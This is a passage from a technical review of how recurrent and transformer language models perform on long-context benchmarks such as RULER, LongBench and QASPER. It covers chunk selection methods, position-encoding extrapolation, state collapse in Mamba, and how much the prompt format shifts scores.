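Recurrent models should have the most trouble when a task has many possible targets and the question comes last. Multi-key 2 and 3 should therefore be the hardest needle tasks, especially multi-key 3 with its long random strings. Multi-query and multi-value require several exact answers, although only four needles matter. Multi-value could be awkward for the delta rule in particular, which is designed to replace the old value when the same key appears again.

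Single needles should be easiest for a fixed-size memory, especially when the filler text is repeated. Variable tracking should also be manageable because the model has to remember only five short statements. Frequent-word extraction requires a few running totals, and a linear-attention state naturally adds things up. Common-word extraction is harder because the model may need a separate total for each of hundreds or thousands of words.

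Lindqvist and Orvieto's results on the needle tasks mostly follow this order. The table gives scores at 4K tokens with the standard prompt, before any special training for recall.

| Task | Transformer | Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 1: number in repeated filler | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Single 2: number in essays | 98 | 55 | 48 |
| Single 3: identifier in essays | 19 | 4 | 6 |
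| Multi-key 1: three distractors | 58 | 21 | 18 |
| Multi-query: four keys | 29 | 17 | 9 |
| Multi-value: four values | 32 | 20 | 13 |

On the multi-key 2 and 3 tasks, the recurrent models got almost nothing right at any length or with any prompt. The transformer scored up to 99% on multi-key 2 and 62% on multi-key 3 when the prompt repeated the exact words before the answer.

The transformer produced only 19% of the identifiers on single 3, but it has no fixed-size state that could explain its low scores. The same is true of Yi-34B's errors in the original RULER study. Small errors also matter more in long strings, because one wrong token makes the whole identifier wrong. With a slightly different prompt, Kimi Delta Attention predicted 91% of the identifier tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but it wrote only 5% of the identifiers without a mistake.

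On four question-answering datasets of natural text, however, Kimi Delta Attention averaged 30.2 and the transformer 29.3. Three of the four have inputs of only about 300 tokens, so the averages are weak evidence that recurrent models handle ordinary questions well and struggle only with exact lookup. On Natural Questions, whose inputs average about 1,800 tokens, the transformer scored 19.4 and Kimi Delta Attention 14.8. QASPER's inputs are more than twice as long as those in Natural Questions.

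## Do these tests require a model to use the whole document?

Many of these tests do not require a model to use the whole document. On long documents, recurrent models often score higher when they answer from one well-chosen chunk than when they read everything. This means that recurrent models handle long inputs badly and that many of the questions depend on only a small part of the text. Transformers gain much less from reading in chunks, and one scored much lower that way on questions that combine several documents.

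### More facts in the same number of tokens

The 2025 paper on OPRM, a method for running recurrent models on long documents, tested recall at a fixed length. Every input had 1,200 tokens and contained between 15 and 160 facts, each pairing a random three-letter string with a five-digit number. Blank lines filled the rest. Falcon-Mamba 7B, a recurrent model, returned the right number about 80% of the time when there were 15 facts, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of facts grew.

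The inputs were short and all the same length, so unfamiliar length can't explain this collapse. A lack of space probably doesn't explain it either, since the state of a model this size contains several million numbers and the 160 facts would fit into about 300 of them. As in the copying experiments, most of the state's capacity seems to go unused, although the developers call the problem "memory overflow".

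### Answering from one chunk

OPRM gives the model less to remember at a time, without further training:

1. It splits the document into chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens.
2. It puts the instructions before each chunk and the question after it, and runs the model on each chunk separately.
3. It discards chunks for which the model's answer is "Error", meaning that the chunk doesn't contain the answer.
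4. From the remaining chunks, it picks the one with the lowest entropy and lets the model write its answer from that chunk's state alone.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, it is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

Suppose the model considers four tokens equally likely after reading one chunk, but after reading another it gives one of them 97% and the other three 1% each. The entropies are 2 bits and about 0.24 bits, so OPRM picks the second chunk. If the model were 99% sure of "Error" for some chunk, the entropy would be even lower, about 0.08 bits, which is why the third step is needed.

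The average LongBench score rose by 14% of its original value for Falcon3-Mamba 7B, 28% for Falcon-Mamba 7B, 50% for RecurrentGemma 9B (which combines recurrence with attention over a short window) and 51% for RWKV-6 7B.

Only part of the gain comes from finding facts. On TREC, where the model learns to classify questions from worked examples in the prompt, RWKV-6's score rose from 1 to 51, probably because one chunk has enough examples to show what a valid answer looks like. The developers tried three chunk sizes and reported the best, which slightly inflates the method's scores. Chunk size made little difference on HotpotQA, but on QASPER the standard deviation across the three sizes was 15% of the mean.

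On LongBench's 200 QASPER questions, Falcon-Mamba improved from 30.2 to 34.7 and RecurrentGemma from 26.1 to 35.5. These gains don't show that one paragraph is enough to answer the questions, since a single chunk can be more than half of an average paper and may well include several of the paragraphs that the annotators marked.

### When a random chunk beats the whole text

The developers used Falcon-Mamba on HotpotQA to compare ways of choosing the 3,000-token chunk. The columns are the benchmark's three length groups.

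| What the model answers from | 0–4K | 4K–8K | 8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 36.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Randomly chosen chunk | 35.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| Chunk with the lowest entropy | 39.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

In the longest group, the model scored 9 points higher when given a random chunk than when given the whole input, even though the chunk left out most of the input and usually at least some of the relevant text.

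Chunking reduces the number of facts in the state and also keeps the input near the lengths the model was trained on, and either effect could explain this gain. The second effect can be large. A small Mamba model trained on 2K-token sequences could find a hidden code in texts of up to 512K tokens with OPRM, but only up to about 16K without it. The HotpotQA result therefore shows that Falcon-Mamba uses long inputs badly, but not how much of the problem is due to memory.

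The model could have scored 27.6 with random chunks even if they rarely contained the answer. GPT-3.5 scored higher than that in LongBench from memory alone, and the comparison above didn't include a run with only the question. The 7.6-point difference between random and selected chunks is better evidence that the model found something useful in the text.

HotpotQA questions are supposed to require several facts, so one chunk works surprisingly well. One question is who polices the neighbourhood where the William Ulmer Brewery is. RecurrentGemma answered "the New York City Police" from the whole text, but correctly named the 83rd Precinct when it used a single chunk. Perhaps that chunk gave both the brewery's neighbourhood and the precinct that polices it. But if the chunk mentioned only one precinct, the model could also have guessed the answer without any information about where the brewery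 was.

### LongBench v2 and the missing comparison

On the LongBench v2 documents with fewer than 150,000 tokens, Falcon-Mamba scored 2.8 with the whole input and 27.7 with chunks. Random guessing gives 25. The first score is low because most of the model's replies didn't name a valid option, so chunking mainly got it to answer in the right format. It is hard to tell from a score this close to chance whether chunking also helped the model understand the documents. Chunking raised Falcon3-Mamba's score from 24.0 to 30.2 and RWKV-6's from 16.3 to 22.9, which is still below chance.

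On the full benchmark, Falcon3-Mamba with chunks scored 30.8. Three transformers of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 30.0, 30.2 and 27.0. With 503 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so these results are consistent with all four being equally good.

But the transformers did not get the same chunking. OPRM could search every part of a document for the best chunk, while the transformers had to process the text in a single pass, and their 128K windows were too small for the longest documents. The comparison shows that a recurrent model with a search procedure is competitive with a transformer without one, which is useful to someone choosing a system, but it can't show that the recurrent model's memory is as good as a transformer's. With OPRM, the memory used also grows with the document, because the model keeps a separate state for every chunk until it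 has chosen one.

A year earlier, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *XL3M*, had tried nearly the same method on a transformer. They cut the text into overlapping segments of 512 tokens, kept the three with the lowest entropy, and had the model answer from those and the prompt, at most 1,792 tokens in all. The model had the same weights as a transformer with a 32K window, but they limited its window to 2K. On the length-balanced version of LongBench, it did about as well as the 32K model, and sometimes better. So a transformer can also do many of these tasks without most of the text. The result is weak evidence about long research papers, because only 24 of the QASPER questions are in the longest group.

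### Transformers and recurrent models with the same choice

*Smooth Reading* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct check by testing both kinds of model with and without splitting the document into chunks. With chunks, the models read them in order and write notes after each. For example, to find the population of the city where the footballer Foeke Booy was born, a model may first note that Leeuwarden has 108,249 inhabitants and learn only from the next chunk that Booy was born there. A method that answers from a single chunk would miss one of the two facts.

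The team fine-tuned every model on the same 48,856 examples, formatted to match how each model would read. Besides RWKV-7, they tested versions of the Qwen2.5 transformer whose attention covers only the last 4K tokens. These versions count as recurrent here because their memory has a fixed size. The table gives LongBench averages.

| Model | Whole input | Chunks with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, full attention | 47.4 | 48.4 |
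| Qwen2.5 3B, 4K attention window | 41.7 | 51.0 |
| RWKV-7 3B | 41.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full attention | 54.6 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4K attention window | 46.2 | 53.9 |

Chunking raised the scores of the models with fixed-size memory by 6.6 to 9.3 points. The full-attention models gained 1 point at the smaller size and lost 3.3 at the larger. This difference supports the view that recurrent models have a specific problem with long inputs, because chunking should have helped both kinds about equally if the benchmark merely contained a lot of distracting text.

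The 7B transformer's results also help show which questions need the whole text. On single-document questions, which include QASPER, its score was nearly the same with chunks (34.4) as without them (34.9). On questions about several documents, chunking lowered its score from 56.7 to 45.4. Having all the documents available at once apparently helped on these questions, although some of the 11-point loss may come from poor notes.

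The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the recurrent models kept their state from one chunk to the next, while the transformer started afresh with each chunk and had only its notes. Letting the transformer keep its cache would have been a fairer test of memory, but would have removed most of the efficiency gains that chunking is meant to provide. Some of the fine-tuning examples also came from the training sets of datasets in LongBench, so the improvements may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

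### Needing all the text, but not all at once

A model may need to read a whole document to answer a question without having to hold all of it in memory. To count the dice rolls in a transcript, for example, a model can read one page at a time and keep a running total.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models read files through a command line, and software regularly condensed their history to keep the context short, typically 16K to 50K tokens. The tests included LongBench v2, a set of questions about groups of reports averaging 100K tokens, and all 13 RULER tasks at 256K and 500K tokens. The models lost little or no accuracy.

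This is good evidence that strong models don't need a long context window to do well on these benchmarks. The models could open as many passages as they liked, though, so it doesn't show that one passage is enough. On RULER's word-counting tasks, a model with a command line can also write a short program to count the words, in which case the score doesn't measure its memory.

RULER's tasks differ in how much text they need. A model can solve the single-needle and multi-key tasks from one chunk if it picks the right one. In multi-query, multi-value and variable tracking, the relevant sentences will usually be in different chunks of a long input. Common-word extraction needs the whole list, because each frequent word may appear once or not at all in a given chunk. Frequent-word extraction is much easier to shortcut, because if the words are in random order, a few thousand tokens will usually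 reveal the top three, however long the input is.

With natural documents, it is harder to know in advance how much of the text a question requires. *LongBench Pro* labels a task "full" if it requires evidence from several distant parts of the document and "partial" if it depends mainly on local passages. Running a model with and without chunking on each group would show whether chunking helps only on partial tasks. Methods that keep several chunks may do well on both. Sheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context*, split texts where neighbouring sentences differ most in meaning and trained a classifier to select the chunks relevant to a question. Their method beat other methods on questions that need one fact and on those that need several, with inputs of up to 256K tokens.

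### Adding memory to Mamba

Other researchers have changed the model itself. *ReMamba* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has Mamba process the input twice. After the first pass, the model scores its internal representations of part of the text for relevance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. These replace that part of the text in the second pass, which shortens the input.

In a preliminary test, they kept representations at random instead, and the average LongBench score was about the same as with the full text. They concluded that ordinary Mamba loses a great deal of information. But the result would look the same if the questions rarely depended on the replaced text. (A representation also carries information about earlier tokens, so even a random selection preserves more than a random selection of words would.)

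ReMamba raised the LongBench average of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model from 24.6 to 27.9, but lowered its QASPER score from 19.0 to 16.8. A transformer of similar size, fine-tuned on the same data, averaged 29.0 and scored 19.7 on QASPER. ReMamba therefore reduced Mamba's average gap to the transformer from 4.4 points to 1.1, but increased the QASPER gap from 0.7 points to 2.9.

*Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added a separate store to Mamba-2. As the model reads, a small added network summarises each stretch of text on one topic in 128 numbers. It later retrieves the summaries most similar to the current one and feeds them back into the model. The store grows with the document, so the model's memory is no longer fixed in size, although it grows far more slowly than a key-value cache.

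The table compares it with three methods that adjust how Mamba-2 updates its state or filters tokens. The averages cover 13 LongBench tasks.

| Version of Mamba-2 | QASPER, 780M | Average, 780M | QASPER, 1.3B | Average, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.5 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| MambaExtend | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| LongMamba | 4.1 | 18.5 | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| LAMB | 3.6 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
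| Hierarchical memory | 4.5 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 22.5 |

Hierarchical memory has the best average at both sizes, but MambaExtend scores highest on QASPER despite having one of the worst averages. The QASPER scores are all too low to be much evidence that the models used the papers, since GPT-3.5 scored higher in LongBench without seeing them.

The 1.3B version with hierarchical memory scored slightly higher than Pythia 1.4B, a comparable transformer, on the LongBench average (21.2 to 20.2). Its advantage came mainly from code and classification. Pythia scored higher on single-document questions (13.2 to 11.8). The team acknowledges that the method is not designed for exact retrieval from large collections of facts, the ability that RULER's hardest needle tasks measure.

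The low QASPER scores probably result more from training than from memory. Before fine-tuning, the Mamba model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment scored 3.7 on QASPER and the transformer scored 3.5. Fine-tuning on instructions and long documents raised both scores by more than 15 points, a much larger gain than any of the memory additions produced.

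## How do scores change as the input gets longer?

Scores usually fall as the input gets longer, and the steepest drop tends to come when the input exceeds the length a model was trained on. Transformers often fail almost completely beyond that point. Recurrent models have no formal limit on input length, but many also fail there, usually less abruptly. The choice of test lengths can therefore change which architecture looks better.

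### Trained, claimed and tested lengths

The length a developer claims for a model can be longer than its training length, and a benchmark can use inputs longer than either. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models, using RULER inputs of up to 32K tokens. The models' claimed lengths ran from 4K for models such as Minerva-7B, an Italian model, to 400K for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The 32K inputs were therefore eight times Minerva's claimed length but only 8% of GPT-5 nano's. A low score at 32K would be unsurprising for Minerva, but it would mean that GPT-5 nano uses even moderately long inputs badly.

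RULER's effective length is measured, so it can be shorter than the claimed length either because the model had too little training on long inputs or because it makes poor use of inputs even at lengths it was trained on.

### Why transformers fail past their training length

Self-attention compares tokens by content, so a transformer needs some other signal for their order. Most current open models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their angles matters. The attention score for two tokens at distance $m$ is then

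$$S(m)=\sum_n r_n\cos(m\,\omega_n+\varphi_n)$$

where $\omega_n$ is the rotation speed of pair $n$, and $r_n$ and $\varphi_n$ depend on the content of the two tokens.

With settings typical of Llama 3, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*).

During training, the fast pairs go through every angle many times, but the slow ones don't. Suppose a pair takes 10,000 tokens to make a full turn and the training length is 4,096 tokens. Training then covers only angles up to 147 degrees for this pair. If $r_n=1$ and $\varphi_n=0$, the pair's contribution falls from 1 to −0.84 over that range. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, the angle is 295 degrees and the contribution has risen to 0.42, so a distant, irrelevant token may get a high score.

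Attention also spreads out as the number of tokens grows. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem alongside the unfamiliar angles. If the relevant token scores 8 points above every other token, the softmax gives it 59% of the weight among 2,048 tokens but only 15% among 16,384. This loss is gradual and isn't specifically tied to the training length, so it can't explain a sudden collapse.

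*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that transformers with relative encodings such as RoPE often work on inputs longer than those they were trained on, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position typically don't. With RoPE, a rule such as "attend to the token five places back" works the same way at position 100 and position 100,000. But finding a needle near the start of a very long input requires attending across distances that never occurred in training.

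One remedy is to compress the positions of a long input into the trained range. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) attributes the success of this approach to the absence of unfamiliar positions. Jet-Long, a recent version that needs no further training, leaves distances of up to 2,048 tokens unchanged. For more distant tokens, it divides each position by a whole number $G$ and rounds down. $G$ is the input length divided by the trained window, rounded up. For a 128K input and a 32K window, $G$ is 4, so tokens 100,000 to 100,003 all get position 25,000.

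Tang and colleagues tested several such methods on Qwen3 base models with a 32K window. The table gives RULER averages over six lengths from 4K to 128K.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 73.1 |
| YaRN | 53.0 | 78.5 |
| Self-Extend | 67.9 | 84.7 |
| Jet-Long | 73.9 | 86.7 |

Jet-Long changes nothing within the 32K window, so its whole gain comes from 64K and 128K. For the 8B model, the gain averages about 41 points across those two lengths, with the same weights and the same tokens in the cache. YaRN, a widely used method, made the small model worse. A comparison between a recurrent model and an "extended" transformer is therefore partly a test of the extension method. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) adds that squeezing positions only delays the failure, because any scheme that gives each token its own position eventually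 runs out of familiar positions.

RoPE may also cause problems at familiar lengths. Fast pairs let a model tell neighbouring tokens apart, but their rapid swings can also make an irrelevant token score higher than a relevant one. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a model can't avoid both problems for a given difference in attention scores. Rescaling the fast pairs, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the largest gains among many tasks, but they suggest that part of a transformer's decline with length is avoidable.

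### Huang's comparison at five lengths

Huang ran RULER on a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two. All three had 2.7 billion parameters, the same training data and a training length of 2K. The study also included models trained under other conditions, such as the transformer Sheared-LLaMA and the recurrent model RWKV-6.

| Model | Training length | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | Average |
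|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2K | 46.6 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 2K | 38.5 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| Hybrid | 2K | 39.1 | 30.4 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 18.8 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 4K | 84.4 | 69.9 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
| RWKV-6 | 4K | 68.1 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 13.8 | 39.7 |

Mamba-2 has a higher average than the transformer over all five lengths, but it scored lower at 1K and 2K, the two lengths the models were trained for. The transformer averages 41.7 over those two lengths, and Mamba-2 averages 35.7. Adding the 4K results puts Mamba-2 slightly ahead, by 28.1 to 27.9. The five-length average mostly reflects how each model handles lengths that neither was trained for, so it is weak evidence of which has the better memory.

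Mamba-2's success was narrow even at 4K, where it scored zero on seven of the eight needle tasks. It scored 60.0 on the other, single 1, which uses a few repeated sentences as filler. At 8K, nearly all of its remaining points came from single 1 and variable tracking, which also uses simple filler sentences. At 16K, the hybrid's few remaining points came almost entirely from frequent-word extraction, which a model can do from a small part of the text.

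RWKV-6's scores declined much more smoothly than the transformers' did, and on single 1 it still had a perfect score at 8K, twice its training length. Sheared-LLaMA scored 21 points higher than RWKV-6 at 4K and then fell to zero. Someone who needs a model for inputs of unpredictable length might reasonably prefer RWKV-6. The two models had different training data, so we can't attribute the gap at 4K to architecture.

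### Where the needle is and what surrounds it

Huang also placed a single needle at different depths. At the training length, the transformer found it 53% of the time at the start, 23% at a depth of 40%, and 56% at the end. Mamba-2 scored 59%, 33% and 66% at the same depths. Huang concludes that all the architectures lose information in the middle, but the results show this clearly only for the models trained on the same data, and weakly for the hybrid. Sheared-LLaMA and RecurrentGemma found nearly every needle at every depth, and RWKV-6 had no consistent pattern.

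These figures combine different kinds of text. For Mamba-2, separating them changes the picture. The table gives the percentage of seven-digit numbers it retrieved.

| Input length | Essays, start | Essays, middle | Essays, end | Repeated sentences, start | Repeated sentences, middle | Repeated sentences, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 86.0 | 73.6 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 55.2 |
| 2K | 45.6 | 20.8 | 65.2 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 66.8 |
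| 4K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 56.8 | 65.6 |

At 2K, scores were lowest for needles in the middle of the input when the surrounding text was essays, but not when it was repeated sentences. Doubling the input from 1K to 2K lowered scores in essays but not in repeated sentences, although both lengths were within the trained range. One would expect this if new content fills or disturbs the model's state much more than repetition does.

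Replacing the number with a long identifier made little difference in Huang's test. At 2K, Mamba-2 retrieved 49.6% of identifiers and 45.6% of numbers when they were at the start of essays. This seems inconsistent with the results of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, whose smaller Mamba-2 did far worse with identifiers. The models and test set-ups differed, and either could explain the discrepancy.

When an input is longer than the training length, the positions of the needles a model finds can show which part of the model found them. Huang gives RecurrentGemma's training length as 2K. At 4K, RecurrentGemma found no needles in the first 40% of the input and nearly all of them from the midpoint on. A memory that reaches back about 2K tokens would produce this pattern, so the model probably found needles with its short-range attention rather than its recurrent state.

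### Why recurrent models fail too

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the collapse with passkey retrieval, in which a model must return a five-digit number hidden in repetitive text. All but the smallest of the official Mamba-2 models tested were nearly perfect within 8K tokens and scored poorly, or zero, beyond 16K. They failed even when the number was near the end of the text. A model that only forgot old tokens would still retrieve recent ones, so the old tokens must have been interfering with the new.

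Mamba-2 hardly used its decay gate. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads examined retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8K tokens. As more tokens arrive, their keys overlap and the errors add up. The values in some heads also grew sharply once the input exceeded the training length.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues made the model forget more without retraining it. They multiplied the decay factor by 0.9999 at every token and cut the strength of new writes by a quarter. Over 32,768 tokens, the extra decay shrinks the oldest contributions to about 4% of what they would otherwise be. Predictions improved on long inputs but got worse on short ones.

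Why would a model with a decay gate not learn to use it? Chen and colleagues argue that the state is too large for the training length. If everything in a training text fits, forgetting brings no benefit. In support, they trained Mamba-2 on inputs of 512 tokens and found that early versions could retrieve passkeys from longer inputs, but lost this ability as training went on. They also measured how long the training inputs must be before a model learns to forget:

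$$T_{\text{forget}}\approx 5.17\,N_S-4.47$$

Here $T_{\text{forget}}$ is in thousands of tokens and $N_S$ is the size of the state in millions of numbers. NVIDIA's Mamba-2 has a state of 58.7 million numbers, for which the formula gives about 300,000 tokens, more than 70 times the model's training length. This is far outside the range of the experiments, so the figure is only a rough indication. But it suggests that enlarging the state to improve recall can make a model worse at lengths it wasn't trained on, unless its training inputs get longer too.

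*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) offers a more general explanation. Models normally start each training text with a state of zeros, so a model trained on 2K-token inputs learns to work only with the states that arise in the first 2K tokens. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at 8,192 tokens as at 2,048.

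Their remedy, called state passing, starts each training text with the final state from an unrelated text. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models with a training length of 2K tokens predicted text well up to 128K tokens. A model could predict well while ignoring all but the last 2K tokens, so they also tested recall. A Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters, fine-tuned on passkey examples 2K tokens long with realistic noise in the starting state, had perfect accuracy at 256K tokens. For models trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters, state passing also raised accuracy on 300-character strings from 27% to 47%.

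These treatments did not change the size of the state, so a recurrent model's collapse beyond its training length is not good evidence that its state is too small.

The sources disagree about the training length of the official Mamba-2 models, and so about where collapse begins relative to it. Chen and colleagues give 8K, while Huang gives 2K, as do Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. If 2K is right, the passkey results show successful retrieval at four times the training length. Huang's scores on the single 1 test, 62.4 at 8K and zero at 16K, fit this reading. Both tests use repetitive filler, however, and with essays as the filler, the same kind of model had already failed at 4K.

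### Extending Mamba without retraining

Two other teams blame the opposite fault, a memory that fades too fast. In Mamba, $\Delta_t$ controls both how strongly the model writes token $t$ into a channel of its state and how much the channel's old content fades. This fading compounds with each token. At a constant rate, a channel that retains 10% of a token's contribution after 2,000 tokens retains only 0.000001% after 16,000.

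Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, found this fading in the layers that normally carry information across long distances. Their method discards the tokens with the smallest $\Delta_t$ before those layers, and keeps fewer tokens in deeper layers. Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, apply a similar idea to individual channels. They identify the channels that retain information across the whole training length and make them skip tokens whose $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold. A skipped token neither enters the channel nor makes the information already there fade. The threshold rises with the input length, so the total fading stays about the same as in training.

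On RULER, Ye and colleagues applied LongMamba to Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid with a training length of 4K.

| Input length | Average, unmodified | Average, LongMamba | Number in essays, unmodified | Number in essays, LongMamba | Variable tracking, unmodified | Variable tracking, LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 7.0 | 31.6 | 11 | 92 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 24K | 7.0 | 22.2 | 9 | 79 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
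| 32K | 2.7 | 13.8 | 0 | 73 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The averages leave out multi-key 2 and 3, where both versions scored about zero. With them included, the 13-task average at 16K would rise from 5.9 to 26.7. LongMamba helped most on the needle tasks, including those that require retrieving four values at once. At 16K, multi-value rose from 8 to 58 and multi-query from 0 to 49, although both scores were below 1 at 32K. LongMamba made little difference to variable tracking or the two word-counting tasks.

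On LongBench-E, the length-balanced version of LongBench, the method raised Mamba-1.4B's average score from 8.4 to 17.3, compared with 13.4 for DeciMamba. Mamba-2 1.3B rose from 8.2 to 17.3 and Zamba2 from 11.4 to 17.8. Most of the gain came from code completion and from tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Mamba-1.4B's QASPER score fell from 3.9 to 2.9. Ye and colleagues used LongBench-E to choose the cut-off that separates the two kinds of channel, so these results are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, because all 16 cut-offs they tried on Mamba-2 gave an average of at least 14.9.

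LongMamba should help whether Mamba forgets too much or too little, because skipping a token both prevents fading and keeps that token from interfering with others. Its success therefore doesn't show which fault Mamba has. The same model may also have both faults, since some channels fade quickly and others hardly at all.

### When more training makes long inputs harder

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that Mamba-2 did well early in training, and badly later, on input lengths it had not been trained on. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, found the same pattern in transformers. They trained 400-million-parameter models on inputs of 2K tokens and tested them on RULER at 4K to 8K. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's weights small, performance on the longer inputs peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and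 then declined. Without weight decay, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, but the score had fallen to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

Dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's internal values to zero during training, reduced the problem. The team took SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained at a length of 4K, limited some of its attention layers to a 4K window, and trained it a little further with dropout at the same length. The model then retrieved single needles with perfect accuracy from inputs 64 times as long. Dropout also increased the input length Mamba-2 could handle on RULER and HELMET at least fourfold.

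A routine training setting can make two models with the same architecture, data and training length differ greatly on long inputs. Comparing architectures at lengths that neither model was trained on is therefore risky, even when the comparison is otherwise fair.

### Short papers, truncation and padding

QASPER can't show how a model behaves at 128K tokens. Its inputs average about 5,000 tokens and the longest have about 22,000, so an average paper fills 4% of a 128K window. A model could fail completely at 30,000 tokens without this lowering its QASPER score. For a model with a training length of 2K, however, the average paper is more than twice as long as anything it trained on. If that model scores low, the cause may be the same as that of the collapse in Huang's study.

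Testers often truncate papers that are too long for a model. If $p$ is the share of questions whose evidence survives the cut, the expected score is

$$p\,s_{\text{kept}}+(1-p)\,s_{\text{lost}}$$

where $s_{\text{kept}}$ and $s_{\text{lost}}$ are the average scores with and without the evidence. Suppose a model with a 4K window gets half of an 8K paper, and that half contains the evidence for half of the questions. If it scores 40 on those and 12 on the others by guessing, the total is 26. Given the whole paper, the same model might score close to zero because the input exceeds its training length. Truncation therefore lowers the best possible score but can raise the actual one, and it hides the failure that a test at 8K should reveal.

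Truncation does more damage when a question requires combining passages. If each of two passages has an independent 50% chance of being kept, both remain for only a quarter of such questions. On QASPER, truncation can also make a question unanswerable from the remaining text, yet the scoring program still marks "unanswerable" as wrong.

Padding keeps all the evidence and makes the input as long as the tester wants, but the added text can itself make the task harder. At 4K tokens, Mamba-2's score for finding a needle at the start was 80.4 when the padding was repeated sentences and zero when it was essays, so the score depends on the type of padding as well as the length. QASPER-MP places a paper among ten others, which are even harder to ignore because they may describe similar datasets and methods. A model that fails there may have trouble with the length, or may have taken its answer from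 the wrong paper. To distinguish between these causes, a tester could keep the length at 50,000 tokens and replace the other papers with text on an unrelated subject.

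## How much does the prompt format change the score?

Prompt format can change a score by ten points or more, and in one case it reduced a working model's scores on two RULER tasks to about zero. Some formats also suit one architecture better than another. A recurrent model has to select what to keep as it processes the text, so it depends more than a transformer on the question coming before the text.

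### A model that answered questions with questions

Mellum 2 is a 12-billion-parameter transformer for programming, made by the software company JetBrains. Its developers used RULER to track progress while they extended its training length from 8K to 128K tokens. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) write in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that, early in this process, the model scored about zero on the question-answering tasks at 128K, but normally on retrieval and word counting. Its replies showed that it was continuing the prompt with more questions in the same style instead of answering, and the scoring program marked every such reply wrong.

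Kojic and colleagues attribute the model's zeros on the two tasks to the prompt format rather than the model's ability. They give no score for a corrected prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two tasks make up about 15% of the RULER average, so if the model would otherwise have scored 50 on them, the zeros lowered its average by 7.7 points. Because of the formatting problem, the team calls its RULER scores conservative and uses them only to rank three ways of extending the model, which scored 64, 52 and 33 at 64K. That ranking probably holds, since the same problem affected the whole extension stage.

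They also chose not to add prompts like RULER's to the training data, because that would have meant training for the benchmark. This was reasonable, but it puts the model at a disadvantage against any competitor trained on such prompts.

If Mellum 2 had been a recurrent model, testers could easily have mistaken its score of zero at 128K for a memory failure. A tester can catch this mistake by reading some of the replies or by running the same prompts on short inputs, where memory is not the problem.

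### Answer openings and chat templates

RULER's needle prompts end with an unfinished sentence, and a number is almost the only natural way to complete it. The variable-tracking prompts also start the answer, and even include how many variables to list ("5 variables"). The question-answering prompts end with just "Answer:", which gives a model much less guidance. This may be why Mellum 2 failed only on those tasks.

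Chat models also expect markers, specified in their chat templates, around each turn of a conversation. Hsieh and colleagues used each model's own template and put the opening words of the answer at the start of the model's turn. For GPT-4, they put these words at the end of the prompt, after an extra instruction to answer directly without explanation.

RULER counts Yi-34B as a chat model but prompts it with the plain format used for base models, which has no chat markers. The classification affects the model's effective length, which is 32K by the threshold for chat models but 64K by the lower threshold for base models.

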